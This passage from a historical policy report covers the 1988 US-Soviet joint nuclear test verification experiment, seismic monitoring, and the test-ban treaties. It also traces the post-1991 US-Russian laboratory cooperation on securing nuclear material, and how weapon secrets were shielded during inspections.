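Participants believe that the experiment led to lasting verification. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* credits the comparison of methods with making the protocol, and therefore ratification, possible. The timing is consistent with this account. The Senate had twice failed to complete ratification while members doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. It consented without opposition two years after the experiment.

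The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), which summarizes more than two years of work, also provides support from outside the group of participants. American experts had calibrated their seismic methods with on-site measurements and learned more about Soviet geology, so they lowered their estimates for both past and current Soviet tests. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation. It thought a few slight ones were possible but saw no clear military reason for them.

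The Bush administration had already softened its language in its February 1990 report to Congress, where it no longer accused Moscow of "likely" violations and referred instead to what "past evidence suggested." The experiment was probably one of several reasons for the change, but it helped end an accusation that had strained relations for most of a decade.

The committee also found that on-site access makes cheating harder, a benefit that comparing accuracy alone would miss. Suppose a country tries to hide the size of a 300-kiloton test by muffling the blast in a large underground cavity. If its rival relies only on distant seismic stations, the country needs to make the test look like 150 kilotons. It has to make the test look nearly nine times smaller than it is if inspectors may visit any test above 35 kilotons. The committee estimated that digging a suitable cavity would take years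 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, with a risk of discovery throughout.

The claim about trust is harder to check. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the Snezhinsk weapons laboratory, recalls an American at Semipalatinsk who said he could no longer imagine the two countries going to war. Avrorin considers this change of attitude the experiment's most important result. Like most people who have written about the experiment, he was looking back on work he valued. The Nevada inspections are more neutral evidence. They continued through a coup and the end of the Soviet state, which shows that the procedures could survive upheaval in Moscow, though relations with Washington were improving at the time.

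### Was CORRTEX a diversion?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that US officials used verification as a pretext to put off a complete test ban, promoting CORRTEX even though seismic methods were already good enough. Both men had ties to seismic monitoring. Van der Vink worked for IRIS, a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the former Soviet Union, and Paine's employer, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sponsored the first stations there.

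Some of their best evidence, however, comes from the other side. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed further limits saw CORRTEX's drawbacks as advantages, because the more time negotiators spent on a method irrelevant to a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist one. Gaffney was himself arguing against a ban, so he had no obvious reason to invent this. White House officials privately gave *Scientific American* a similar account.

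The administration's response to seismic monitoring, the alternative to CORRTEX, also suggests that finding the better method was not its main goal. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing. The White House rejected the idea, even as it criticized seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet soil. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing such stations with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose."

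Their technical argument is partly right. Several scientists, including Evernden and Marsh, had made it before the experiment. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed neglect of geology for false charges of Soviet cheating. The results from Kazakhstan later supported these scientists. But the Senate committee, which had access to classified evidence, judged on-site measurement "generally" more accurate and expected seismic stations inside the Soviet Union to add little at these yields. Most of its witnesses came from the government and the weapons laboratories, though it also heard from outside experts. Seismic methods could have verified compliance with the 150-kiloton limit reasonably well, but on-site access still made cheating harder.

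Van der Vink and Paine are clearly right that CORRTEX cannot verify a complete ban, but the diversion may not have delayed one. They write that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several administrations to stop testing. If so, the Reagan administration would probably have found other grounds for refusing. C. Paul Robinson, who negotiated the protocol, later testified on the complete ban as director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, and warned of "an intolerable disadvantage" if others secretly ran tests too small to detect (quoted in Schneider 2025, *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*). That objection has nothing to do with measuring 150-kiloton explosions. And once Congress wanted to stop testing, it did so, only two years after ratification.

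Moscow's motives are less clear. Soviet negotiators had preferred a complete ban as early as 1974, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. In August 1985 the Soviet Union began a 19-month pause in testing and invited the United States to join. Even with the pause, it conducted 61 explosions from 1984 through 1987, compared with 62 by the United States.

One explanation for Moscow's acceptance of CORRTEX comes from a Soviet foreign ministry official, who told Paine in 1990 that, after the pause failed to win over Washington, Moscow avoided offending it in order to protect agreements on strategic and conventional weapons. This fits the sequence of events but rests on one unnamed official. Van der Vink and Paine also speculate that Soviet weapons scientists welcomed CORRTEX as a way to relieve pressure at home for a ban, but they cite only the scientists'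 friendly response to the American proposal. In February 1992, President Yeltsin quietly ordered preparations for two to four Arctic tests in case the moratorium ended. The order shows that Russia wanted to be able to resume testing, but it does not show what the scientists wanted in 1988.

### Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union

Private scientists had been recording seismic waves in the Soviet Union for two years by the time of the experiment. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary stations around the Kazakhstan test site. An earlier official attempt had failed. The United States proposed a station in the Russian city of Obninsk in 1979 and Moscow accepted, but Washington then decided that export controls imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan prevented it from supplying the equipment.

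As part of the private project, Soviet scientists also brought instruments to Nevada, where the two teams recorded test blasts with more than 150 monitors. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* that high-frequency waves traveled at least 400 miles through Kazakhstan's granite but only about 250 miles through Nevada's fractured rock. The granite had made large Soviet tests look bigger than they were, and it would also make small ones easier to detect. Thomas Cochran, who co-directed the project, concluded that Russians would find it harder than Americans to monitor a complete test ban.

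In April 1988 IRIS and the Geological Survey set up a larger program with the Soviet Academy, which continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. By 1993 it had 11 stations operating from the Caucasus to the Pacific and 7 more being installed, while a comparable number of American stations sent data to Russia. Seismologists could also use the recordings to study earthquakes, so they had a reason to keep the stations running even when nobody was testing nuclear weapons.

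The Senate committee's doubts about such stations concerned explosions near 150 kilotons, which instruments on other continents record easily. But under a complete ban, analysts must find small, undeclared explosions among earthquakes and mine blasts, and a nearby station helps a great deal with that.

### From the stations to a global network

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. Its monitoring system was to have 321 stations, 170 of them seismic. The treaty's list of stations includes several sites from the program that IRIS helped start, among them Obninsk, Arti and Talaya in Russia, Garni in Armenia and Ala-Archa in Kyrgyzstan. The program had shown that Moscow would accept permanent instruments on its territory, but it was one of several origins of the monitoring system. Seismologists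 from many countries had also been running trials of a global data exchange since the 1980s.

The network grew quickly even though the treaty never entered into force. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) counts 3 certified stations in October 2000 and 264 in February 2011. In 2002, an expert panel judged that the complete network would detect and identify any explosion of at least 1 kiloton if the testing country did not try to hide it. Confirming that a blast of less than a few kilotons was nuclear might require an on-site inspection.

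American intelligence has more sensitive equipment, but much of what it records is secret. The international network gives Washington data it can discuss openly with other governments, including data from places where it could not easily put its own instruments. The two systems also share 22 seismic stations. Far more of the seismic work remained in use than of CORRTEX.

It is vulnerable to the host country interrupting the data, a problem that on-site teams with their own recorders can partly avoid. Schneider, who believes that Russia and China test covertly, quotes a 2020 State Department report that China "frequently blocked the flow of data" from its stations, for up to a year at a time.

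### Laws, equipment and habits

The legal duties have lasted unevenly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* still lists the United States as a party to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Under that treaty, Russia has the right to measure any U.S. underground test above 50 kilotons. The complete ban cannot take effect unless the United States, Russia and China all ratify it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the United States signed it in 1996 but the Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and China has signed but not ratified it.

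The seismic network runs every day, but neither country has sent people and equipment to measure the yield of the other's explosions on site since Junction. In the mid-1990s, the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency described the testing treaties as "not active" in its booklet *A New Era in Arms Control*, but promised to stay ready in case testing resumed.

Some joint verification work continued after the two countries stopped nuclear testing. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes an October 1998 meeting at Snezhinsk, where American and Russian specialists practiced inspections under the comprehensive test ban. They tested how an inspection team would work and looked for treaty provisions that the two sides might read differently. The CTBTO, the test ban organization in Vienna, later took over most of this work. It ran a field exercise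 at Semipalatinsk in 2008 and took about 50 experts from more than 30 countries to the Nevada site in 2016.

The two original partners gradually lost the habit of cooperating. Official American and Russian delegations marked the experiment's 25th anniversary together in Nevada in 2013. Neither government marked the 30th, and veterans from Snezhinsk wrote to Hecker that they hoped cooperation would resume. Personal ties had survived, but the veterans could not reopen a test site without government approval.

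### Testing and arms control in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that officials' later statements did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. According to Russia Matters, President Putin replied in November that Russia would keep to the complete test ban but would respond if the United States tested.

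Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. That same month, Washington accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests. By September, the voluntary moratorium on testing that the major nuclear powers had observed since the 1990s was in question, as Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported for the 30th anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

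The dispute with China is about whether a small nuclear explosion, very different from those of 1988, happened at all. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives and was meant to help detect the kind of muffled test that China allegedly conducts.

Open Nuclear Network (2024) found that the monitoring network can detect all but the smallest test explosions, and proposed site visits to clear up doubts about ambiguous activity. In 2023, the United States had similarly proposed that rivals observe each other's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Dialogue on the proposal had not begun by the end of that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*.

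*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, October 6, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for mutual visits to nuclear sites with China. The two governments have no nuclear testing treaty in force between them, so they would start with less than Washington and Moscow had in 1988, when teams could measure tests against a written limit of 150 kilotons.

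## What did American and Russian weapons laboratories do together after 1991, and did it last?

American and Russian weapons laboratories began joint physics experiments in 1993, and a year later they used the same contacts to start securing Russia's plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The security work spread to dozens of sites and cost the United States more than $1 billion. Russia ended nearly all of it in December 2014. By then Russian sites had generally become better at running their own security, but without access, American teams cannot check whether the improvement lasted.

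Los Alamos staff described the early years in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table in Los Alamos Science, which their own laboratory published while the program still needed money from Congress. The main check on their account is the work of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress and examined the security work repeatedly between 2000 and 2020. Its auditors had no stake in the friendships between American and Russian laboratory staff, but they relied heavily on Energy Department records, and Russia kept them out of many sites.

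### Unpaid scientists and uncounted plutonium

According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), Russia inherited an estimated 603 metric tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in forms attractive to thieves, enough for almost 40,000 bombs. A bomb needs as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The material was not very radioactive, and one or two people could have carried some of it away in portable containers.

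The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material mainly by watching the people who handled it and punishing offenders severely. A chief designer at Sarov told John Shaner, a Los Alamos physicist, that his country had relied on closed borders and a disciplined army, and now had neither. Russia also lacked reliable inventories. Ron Augustson, who led the Los Alamos work on material security, learned that Russian plants kept vast paper records that nobody checked. When a plant had more plutonium than it needed, the staff set the surplus aside for later and eventually lost track of it. An employee could have stolen from such a reserve without creating a discrepancy in the records.

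Many of these employees were not receiving regular pay. Steve Younger, who ran fusion research at Los Alamos, compared their situation in 1992 to that of a parent who cannot buy insulin for a diabetic child. Washington feared that weapons scientists would leave for Iran or Iraq. Hecker thought this unlikely because they were patriots, and his colleague Joseph Pilat said that this danger and that of theft were both exaggerated. But the fear of theft had some basis. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) cites press reports that Georgian authorities caught a Russian citizen trying to sell about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium, far too little for a bomb.

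### Why the laboratories began with physics

On December 16, 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked the directors of the American laboratories how to keep Soviet weapons scientists at home. Hecker suggested asking the scientists' own directors, and Watkins told him to do so. The exchange of visits followed in February 1992.

Soviet scientists had been proposing joint work for more than two years by then. Alexander Pavlovskii, a physicist at Sarov, sent a written offer to Max Fowler of Los Alamos in June 1989. In September 1991 two of Pavlovskii's colleagues handed an American visitor a fusion proposal that Sarov's director had signed. On the American side, Shaner drafted a plan for cooperation in December 1990, but the National Security Council was busy with the Gulf War and did not respond for about nine months.

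During the February visits, the directors drew up a list of topics ranging from basic experiments to the control of nuclear material and the safety of weapons. Watkins approved the basic science almost immediately and sent everything else to a slower review by several agencies. The laboratories started with physics partly because they had permission for nothing else. Physics also suited the Russians, who wanted recognition after decades of secrecy and thought working with Los Alamos would help them win money from their own government. Even so, Younger crossed out large parts of one Russian list because the topics were too sensitive or classified.

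In June 1992 Vladimir Belugin, Sarov's director, complained to a Los Alamos team that Americans "talk, talk, talk but never do anything." He warned that without a real agreement this visit would be their last. By the end of the week the two sides had agreed on two sets of experiments. Under contracts signed that October, Los Alamos paid Sarov $100,000 to test a large generator in Russia and another $100,000 for five generators of a different type to use in New Mexico. The Energy Department provided no money, so Los Alamos used its own research budget. It paid only for finished work and did not track how Sarov spent the money. The price was low compared with the almost $300,000 Los Alamos had spent in the early 1980s just to copy one of Pavlovskii's designs.

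These generators use explosives to squeeze a magnetic field into a small space, which produces extremely strong fields and electric currents. For the first joint experiment, at Sarov in September 1993, the Russians supplied a ten-foot-tall generator and the Americans fitted it with their own measuring instruments. The test succeeded. A month later, eight Russians came to Los Alamos, where the two teams measured how strong a magnetic field had to be to stop a high-temperature superconductor from superconducting. The laboratories continued such experiments for fifteen years, according to a PONARS Eurasia memo by Alla Kassianova, a Stanford researcher who worked on Hecker's book.

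Pilat noted that many Americans saw no national interest in keeping Russia's weapons laboratories healthy. Shaner answered that as long as Russia had nuclear weapons, it needed people who knew how to look after them. Hecker conceded that the program had probably not turned weapons designers into civilian scientists, which he did not think was a realistic goal. He considered the work on nuclear material the program's main achievement.

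### From physics to plutonium

Russian scientists were slow to admit that their plutonium was at risk. In February 1992 Hecker asked how they would confirm within a few hours that none was missing, and got no answer. Belugin conceded only in June 1994, after repeated questions, that he could not rule out that someone was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox.

The two governments had meanwhile made little progress. In November 1991 Congress had set aside $400 million from the Defense Department's budget to help the Soviet Union dismantle and protect its weapons, under a program known as Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors. One project was a secure storage facility for material from dismantled warheads. American and Russian specialists began planning it in August 1992, but the Defense Department wanted to spend all the money in the United States, which left nothing for Russian workers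 or equipment. Work on the facility stopped in December 1993.

In the spring of 1994, members of Congress criticized Charles Curtis, a senior Energy Department official, over reported thefts of nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. Hecker met Curtis the next day and proposed adding work on securing nuclear material to the laboratories' existing contract with Sarov. Curtis found $2 million for the work. Younger called Radi Il'kaev, one of Sarov's leaders, and the Russian side agreed within a weekend. Hecker and Belugin signed the first six contracts in June.

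By January 1995 Sarov had a working demonstration that officials from other Russian institutes could visit. Central computers monitored the equipment and sounded an alarm when they detected an unauthorized change. Half of the equipment was Russian. The laboratory program's budget for nuclear material protection, control and accounting grew from $2 million to $45 million by 1996, and the number of Russian institutes taking part rose from one to eight.

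### Was the laboratory route faster?

| | Laboratory route | Government route |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Laboratory directors, with approval from both capitals | The two governments, after talks among many agencies |
| Who paid | Los Alamos for the physics, the Energy Department for material security | The Defense Department at first, the Energy Department from fiscal 1996 |
| Where the money went | Largely to Russian institutes, for finished work | At first to American companies, for goods and services |
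| First project in material security | Demonstration at Sarov, running about seven months after the contracts | Storage site, begun in 1992, suspended in 1993 and still unfinished in 1996 |

The laboratory route looks much faster partly because a demonstration is a far smaller job than a national storage site. The Russians who planned the demonstration had also already spent nearly two years discussing the same technology with Los Alamos specialists as part of the official storage project. Pilat thought Russian officials were at least as responsible as American ones for the deadlock between the governments.

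The rules for spending money mattered. When the Energy Department took over the official material-security program in fiscal 1996, it copied the laboratories' practice of paying Russians for work and buying Russian equipment. Around the same time, the two governments agreed on a one-page statement that opened six more facilities to the work, two of them in the nuclear weapons complex. Personal relations had improved by then too, but the expansion suggests that a government program could also move quickly once Russian institutes stood to gain from it.

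The official Nunn-Lugar program also did things that no laboratory could. It helped return Soviet warheads to Russia from Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus, and it paid for the destruction of missile silos. Hecker credited it with giving the laboratories political cover, without which critics would have accused them of making foreign policy.

### An upgrade at a naval fuel store

Reactor fuel for Russian warships and submarines can contain highly enriched uranium. In the 1990s, the Northern and Pacific Fleets kept tens of tons of fuel at poorly protected sites. The U.S. Energy Department helped the Russian navy build two storage complexes, including Site 49 in the Murmansk region, and consolidate the fuel at them.

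The new Site 49 had fences, alarms, video cameras and a building with strengthened walls and ceilings. It also had a monitor to detect employees leaving with uranium. The United States gave the guards radios, helmets, bulletproof vests and barriers that stop gunfire, but could not give them weapons or pay their salaries. Specialists from the American laboratories judged that the changes had significantly reduced the risk of theft, though they generally relied on documents and interviews rather than site visits.

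The equipment varied by site. At Mayak, a major producer of plutonium for Russian weapons, more than 5,000 containers of plutonium lay in trenches. American teams had interlocking one-ton concrete blocks placed over the trenches, and each container got a bar code and a seal that shows tampering.

Most sites with dangerous material were supposed to receive upgrades in two stages. Rapid upgrades took six to twelve months and included bricked-up windows, stronger doors and a rule that no one could handle the material alone. Comprehensive upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion sensors, central alarm stations and computerized inventories. Most of the protection against theft by employees came in the second stage.

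### How much material did the program secure?

The totals come from a series of audits. The earliest here, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, gives the position in February 2000.

| Date | Buildings with some upgrades | Material in those buildings | Spending to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2000 | 113 of 332, in Russia and neighboring countries | Small amounts in most buildings | — |
| February 2001 | 115 of 252, in Russia | 192 of 603 tons | $558 million in Russia, through fiscal 2000 |
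| September 2006 | 175 of 210, in Russia and other countries | About 300 tons | $1.3 billion in all countries |

These figures make progress look smoother than it was because the set of buildings changed from one audit to the next. The Energy Department also counted a building as "secured" after only the rapid upgrades. In 2006, 51 of the 175 buildings it counted as secured still needed the remaining upgrades, so only 124 of the 210 planned buildings, or 59%, were complete. The joint plan for finishing the work left out two Russian sites that assemble and dismantle warheads, where the department believed there were hundreds of tons of material.

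In 1995 the department expected to finish installing the systems by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001 it planned to spend $2.2 billion through 2020, partly because it had found about three times as many buildings that needed work and the Russian economy had collapsed in 1998. The Energy and Defense Departments spent a further $920 million through fiscal 2006 on security at 62 sites for finished warheads and on moving warheads safely.

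Outside reviewers agreed that the work had helped. McMahon (2001) reported for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that a study by two American think tanks had found significant progress. But neither the study nor the audits could measure how many thefts the program prevented. Even if no thefts were known, material could have gone missing from sites with poor inventories.

Getting rid of bomb material is the surest way to prevent its theft, so under a related program Russian sites diluted highly enriched uranium until it was useless for weapons. They had converted only 1.6 tons by December 2000, against a goal of 24 tons by 2010. World Nuclear News' *Security of Russian nuclear facilities enhanced* later put the total at more than 9.2 tons. Some institutes resisted because their employees received higher pay and earlier retirement for working with nuclear material. Officials at one conversion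 site said other sites were keeping their uranium, hoping for more American money.

### Did Russian sites maintain the upgrades?

Auditors who visited nine Russian sites around 2000 saw strong vault doors and working alarm stations, but also saw how easily people could defeat the new equipment. At one site, staff left a gate open and unguarded to avoid using its combination lock. At another, guards did not react when the auditors set off the metal detectors. A third site had received heavy containers that bolted to the floor, but some stood empty while nuclear material remained in older ones.

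In the worst case GAO describes, the Energy Department completed its upgrades at a site in 1998 without a specific plan for maintaining them. Russia then refused the Americans access from 1999 through 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in severe disrepair, and the department spent about $800,000 to fix it.

Money was a common problem. In September 2006 a deputy head of Rosatom, Russia's nuclear agency, said the country no longer needed American assistance. Yet officials at three of the four civilian institutes that auditors visited that year worried that they could not afford to maintain the systems without it. Eight sites also had American-funded measuring equipment that lacked Russian certification, so the Russian government might not pay for its upkeep.

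The United States responded by spending more on the institutions that would have to take over. It supported two Russian training centers and a graduate program in Moscow for security managers, helped write regulations, and trained Russian inspectors. Much was missing when these efforts began. In 2001 Russia had about half the regulations it needed, and only 20% of sites with weapons-usable material were reporting to the new national inventory.

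In April 2007 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that ran the program, announced that Russia had agreed to preserve the upgrades. William Tobey, the agency's nonproliferation chief, said the agreement would protect American investments (NNSA, 2007). In 2010 GAO questioned whether senior Russian leaders were committed to the cooperation and judged Russia unlikely to be ready to take over by the legal deadline of January 2013. Congress moved the deadline to 2018.

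The best evidence on Russian practice comes from the last American assessments, mostly made between 2012 and 2014. They rated 25 sites on seven points, such as staff training, equipment maintenance and regular testing. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compared these ratings with those GAO had reported in 2010 and found about 50 percent more high ratings and about half as many low ones. The sites had improved most in organizing and planning security. Project teams still had concerns about testing, funding and how quickly guards would respond. The teams were partly grading their own work, so they had a reason to be generous, but their final reports listed many problems.

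### How the cooperation ended

Russia withdrew in stages. In 2005 it let an agreement on warhead safety and security research, which had taken effect in 1995, expire. In June 2013 it declined to renew the umbrella agreement that had been the legal basis for Nunn-Lugar projects, though a 2003 multilateral agreement allowed joint security work to continue. That September, Russia and the United States signed a new nuclear research agreement that could have covered further projects between the laboratories.

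In 2014, Russia intervened in Ukraine and the United States imposed sanctions. Contacts between the two countries' nuclear scientists then froze, according to the Stanley Foundation, and Russia refused to help prepare the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. Russia also told the United States that most joint security projects in Russia would end on December 31, 2014.

Some of the work was unfinished. At one site, several kilometers of new fencing, guard towers and sensors were not fully installed. At another, Russia ended the cooperation before signing contracts for a $1 million project to move guards closer to the material and a $300,000 update to the alarm software.

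On the American side, Congress largely prohibited the National Nuclear Security Administration from funding new work in Russia, beginning with fiscal 2015. Energy secretaries could waive the ban, but none had done so by 2020, and Congress had by then made a waiver harder to justify. The International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union and Japan had funded to give weapons scientists civilian work, left Moscow for Kazakhstan in 2015. The 2013 research agreement had also been suspended by 2020.

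### Russian sites since 2014

Few Americans have visited Russian nuclear material sites since the cooperation ended. Russia declined to let its officials speak to the auditors for their 2020 report, which relies on American officials, laboratory staff and six outside experts.

The people interviewed saw some signs that Russia had kept up parts of the system. It had continued to improve its regulations, and sites were receiving money for security, though probably not enough to replace the American funds. But nobody interviewed could say how well the sites followed the rules, and they believed that fines for violations were negligible. The outside experts expected Russia to maintain its fences and guards but doubted that it was doing enough to prevent theft by employees. One noted that the security services had tightened control over the closed nuclear cities. This might deter thieves for now,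 but it could also make managers complacent about inventories. Such control resembles the Soviet approach, which worked only as long as the state was strong.

One working relationship survived the break: American specialists continued to advise Rostekhnadzor, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, and provided technical support on 11 regulations. The National Nuclear Security Administration considered this an exchange in which both sides shared the costs, so the ban on assistance did not apply. The audit was published two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it does not show whether even this contact continues.

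### Did trust or money matter more?

Kassianova argues that years of joint science created enough trust for the laboratories to take on more sensitive problems. The weekend of telephone calls in 1994 is good evidence for this, since official talks on the same subject had been stalled for nearly two years. The Soviet offers of 1989 also show that scientists wanted to work together before the worst of the economic crisis.

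Money also mattered a great deal, by the participants' own accounts. In August 1993 Belugin told Younger privately that Sarov lacked regular salaries and medical supplies for children, and that if America did not help, "we are going to have to do something else." Hecker recalls that the Russians trusted Younger, who became "golden in their eyes" by delivering the first American money that Sarov received. Sarov's leaders at first dismissed the International Science and Technology Center because they preferred to work with Americans alone. That is weak evidence that they put trust ahead of money, because the Center had no real money to give until 1994. Two years later, Shaner estimated that Sarov and Snezhinsk were probably receiving between a quarter and a third of its funds.

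Trust between scientists helped but was not decisive. A decade of friendship with weapons designers had not overcome Russian secrecy about their buildings, and the weapons laboratories were the hardest places for Americans to work. By 2001 Russia was denying Americans physical access to 73% of the buildings in its weapons complex that needed upgrades, but to none of the navy's. Personal contacts had helped with the navy too, because specialists at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute had introduced the Americans to it. GAO reported that the risk of theft at Sarov remained high seven years after the first joint experiment.

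Trust probably explains why the laboratories could start so quickly, while Russian need and American money better explain why the work grew so large. Russia's growing reluctance after 2005 fits this account, since its economy had recovered by then, but its worsening relations with Washington could also explain it. The scientists still trusted each other, and in 2016 laboratory staff in both countries still wanted to work together, but neither government would let them. Chinese AI developers are not short of money as Sarov was, so the United States could not count on money as an incentive in a joint test.

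## How were weapon secrets protected during work with Soviet and Russian scientists?

American, Soviet and Russian specialists protected weapon secrets mainly by limiting what a visitor's instruments could record. In 1988 they used recorders designed not to capture signals that reveal how a bomb works. Later they built machines that measured plutonium inside a sealed container and showed an inspector only green and red lights. The laboratories also kept classified subjects off the agenda and controlled where visitors went. Both sides still learned a lot about each other, partly from things nobody had thought to classify.

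### What a visitor to a test site could learn

CORRTEX estimates a nuclear test's yield from the crushing of a buried cable, and using it meant letting foreigners watch the preparations. Drilling the holes and lowering the device took eight to ten weeks, so Lamb expected visitors to spend about ten weeks at the site before each explosion. If the two countries routinely monitored each other's large tests, dozens of foreign specialists would be at the site almost all the time.

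The visitors also had to examine the outside of the canister that held the nuclear charge. In an American weapon test, about 50 to 250 pipes and cables ran from the canister up to instruments on the surface, and their arrangement could suggest what the designers wanted to learn. The risk of revealing secrets was greatest for directed-energy weapons, which were meant to channel a bomb's energy into a beam. Their canisters and instruments were larger and more complicated, and Lamb warns that even an external inspection could reveal sensitive design information.

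The cable was another risk. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, and a long cable near the device acts as an antenna. Anyone who recorded the pulse in detail could learn about the weapon's design and performance.

### How the 1988 rules limited the instruments

The choice of method for measuring yield gave some protection. Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris is precise, but it can also reveal how a device was built and how well it worked. CORRTEX reveals less because it tracks the shock wave through the rock, after the charge has released its energy.

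American engineers designed the CORRTEX recorder to avoid picking up sensitive information from the explosion's electromagnetic pulse. CORRTEX sends a pulse down its cable at most once every 10 microseconds, which is often enough to follow a shock wave through rock but far too slow to follow the explosion inside the bomb, where the nuclear charge heats to about 10 million degrees within roughly a microsecond. Lamb notes that the United States could insist on the same design for Soviet recorders in Nevada. He also suggests placing recorders in Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block electromagnetic signals.

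The agreement on the 1988 experiment limited the bandwidth of the instruments, meaning the highest signal frequency they could follow. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that exceeded the limit. Their 7-gigahertz bandwidth let them follow a signal that oscillates 70,000 times in the 10 microseconds between two CORRTEX pulses. Don Eilers, a Los Alamos specialist who had helped develop CORRTEX, told Los Alamos Science that the oscilloscopes could have recorded classified information about the device.

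Eilers thought Mikhailov only wanted to unsettle the Americans and show that Soviet technology was good. Hecker remembered Mikhailov eagerly showing him one of the oscilloscopes in the Soviet instrument trailer, which a spy would be unlikely to do. But the host could not have known Mikhailov's motives in advance, so a limit on bandwidth would protect secrets only if someone checked the equipment when it arrived.

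Each country exploded its own device in a test arranged for the experiment, so it could choose a device and a canister that revealed little. Lamb points out that Moscow's original proposal to swap charges would have needed some way to keep the visitors' weapon design secret from the hosts.

The restrictions on canisters would have interfered somewhat with American weapon tests, but the weapons laboratories and the Energy Department reviewed the restrictions and decided they could accept them for several years. The Reagan administration also judged that Soviet visitors would be an acceptable security risk in Nevada. It had a reason to play down the risk, because it was trying to persuade Moscow to accept American visitors on the same terms. The laboratories had less reason to do so, since their own secrets and test schedules were at stake.

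### What the 1990 protocol added

The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty covered ordinary weapon tests, so a host could no longer count on choosing a convenient nuclear device. Specialists from the American laboratories and the Pentagon worked with Soviet scientists on what they called anti-intrusiveness devices, which kept classified signals from reaching the other side through its sensing cables. These devices had to let through the signal from the crushed cable and block everything else. If the hosts had designed them alone, the visitors might have suspected that they also altered the yield reading. Because both sides worked on the design, each could check that the devices did only what they had agreed.

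Settling the details of these devices took longer than the treaty. In October 1990, four months after the presidents signed the protocol, Mikhailov spent three days in Moscow working on them with an American team. He was a deputy minister by then, but according to Eilers he still knew the technical issues thoroughly.

The protocol also allows the host to inspect the visitors' equipment. The visitors bring two identical sets, and the host can choose one for the test and examine the other. To be sure of getting a hidden recorder into the test, the visitors would have to put one in both sets, and the host could then find it in the set it examines.

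Joseph Pilat of Los Alamos recalled that the most difficult issues were the political ones of announcing a test well in advance and having foreigners at the site. Even small rules about movement caused friction. When the first American team visited Semipalatinsk in January 1988, armed guards surrounded its hotel and stopped the Americans about 50 yards short of the distance the two sides had agreed they could walk. The head of the American delegation had to settle the matter with the Soviet general who commanded the test site.

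### Keeping secrets off the agenda

In the laboratory exchanges after 1991, scientists protected weapon secrets mainly by choosing subjects that avoided them. Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* collects participants' memories from both countries. David Nokes, who ran much of the work for the Sandia weapons laboratory, recalled that the Americans chose warhead safety and security partly because they could discuss something important without running into classification rules. Radi Il'kaev of Sarov said that his Russian colleagues also wanted topics that were useful to them but did not touch on sensitive research, and that they knew the Americans were ahead in safety technology.

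The early workshops dealt with containers that can survive accidents, hazardous materials and the handling of explosives. Sandia was designing a container to transport and store pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, so its engineers needed to know how big Russian pits were and how much heat they gave off. Even this work could involve secrets, because both facts are clues to a weapon's design. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the container, remembered that Il'kaev identified the issues the project had to address and dismissed the rest.

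The United States and Russia approved work differently. Several American agencies had to review everything, and Nokes complained that many of their officials still saw Russia as the enemy. The State Department approved joint seminars, and the American team spoke from government-issued talking points at a formal meeting in August 1993. In Russia, Lev Ryabev, a senior atomic energy ministry official, vetted projects for the International Science and Technology Center, which funded civilian work for weapons scientists. He said he could tell immediately which projects were possible.

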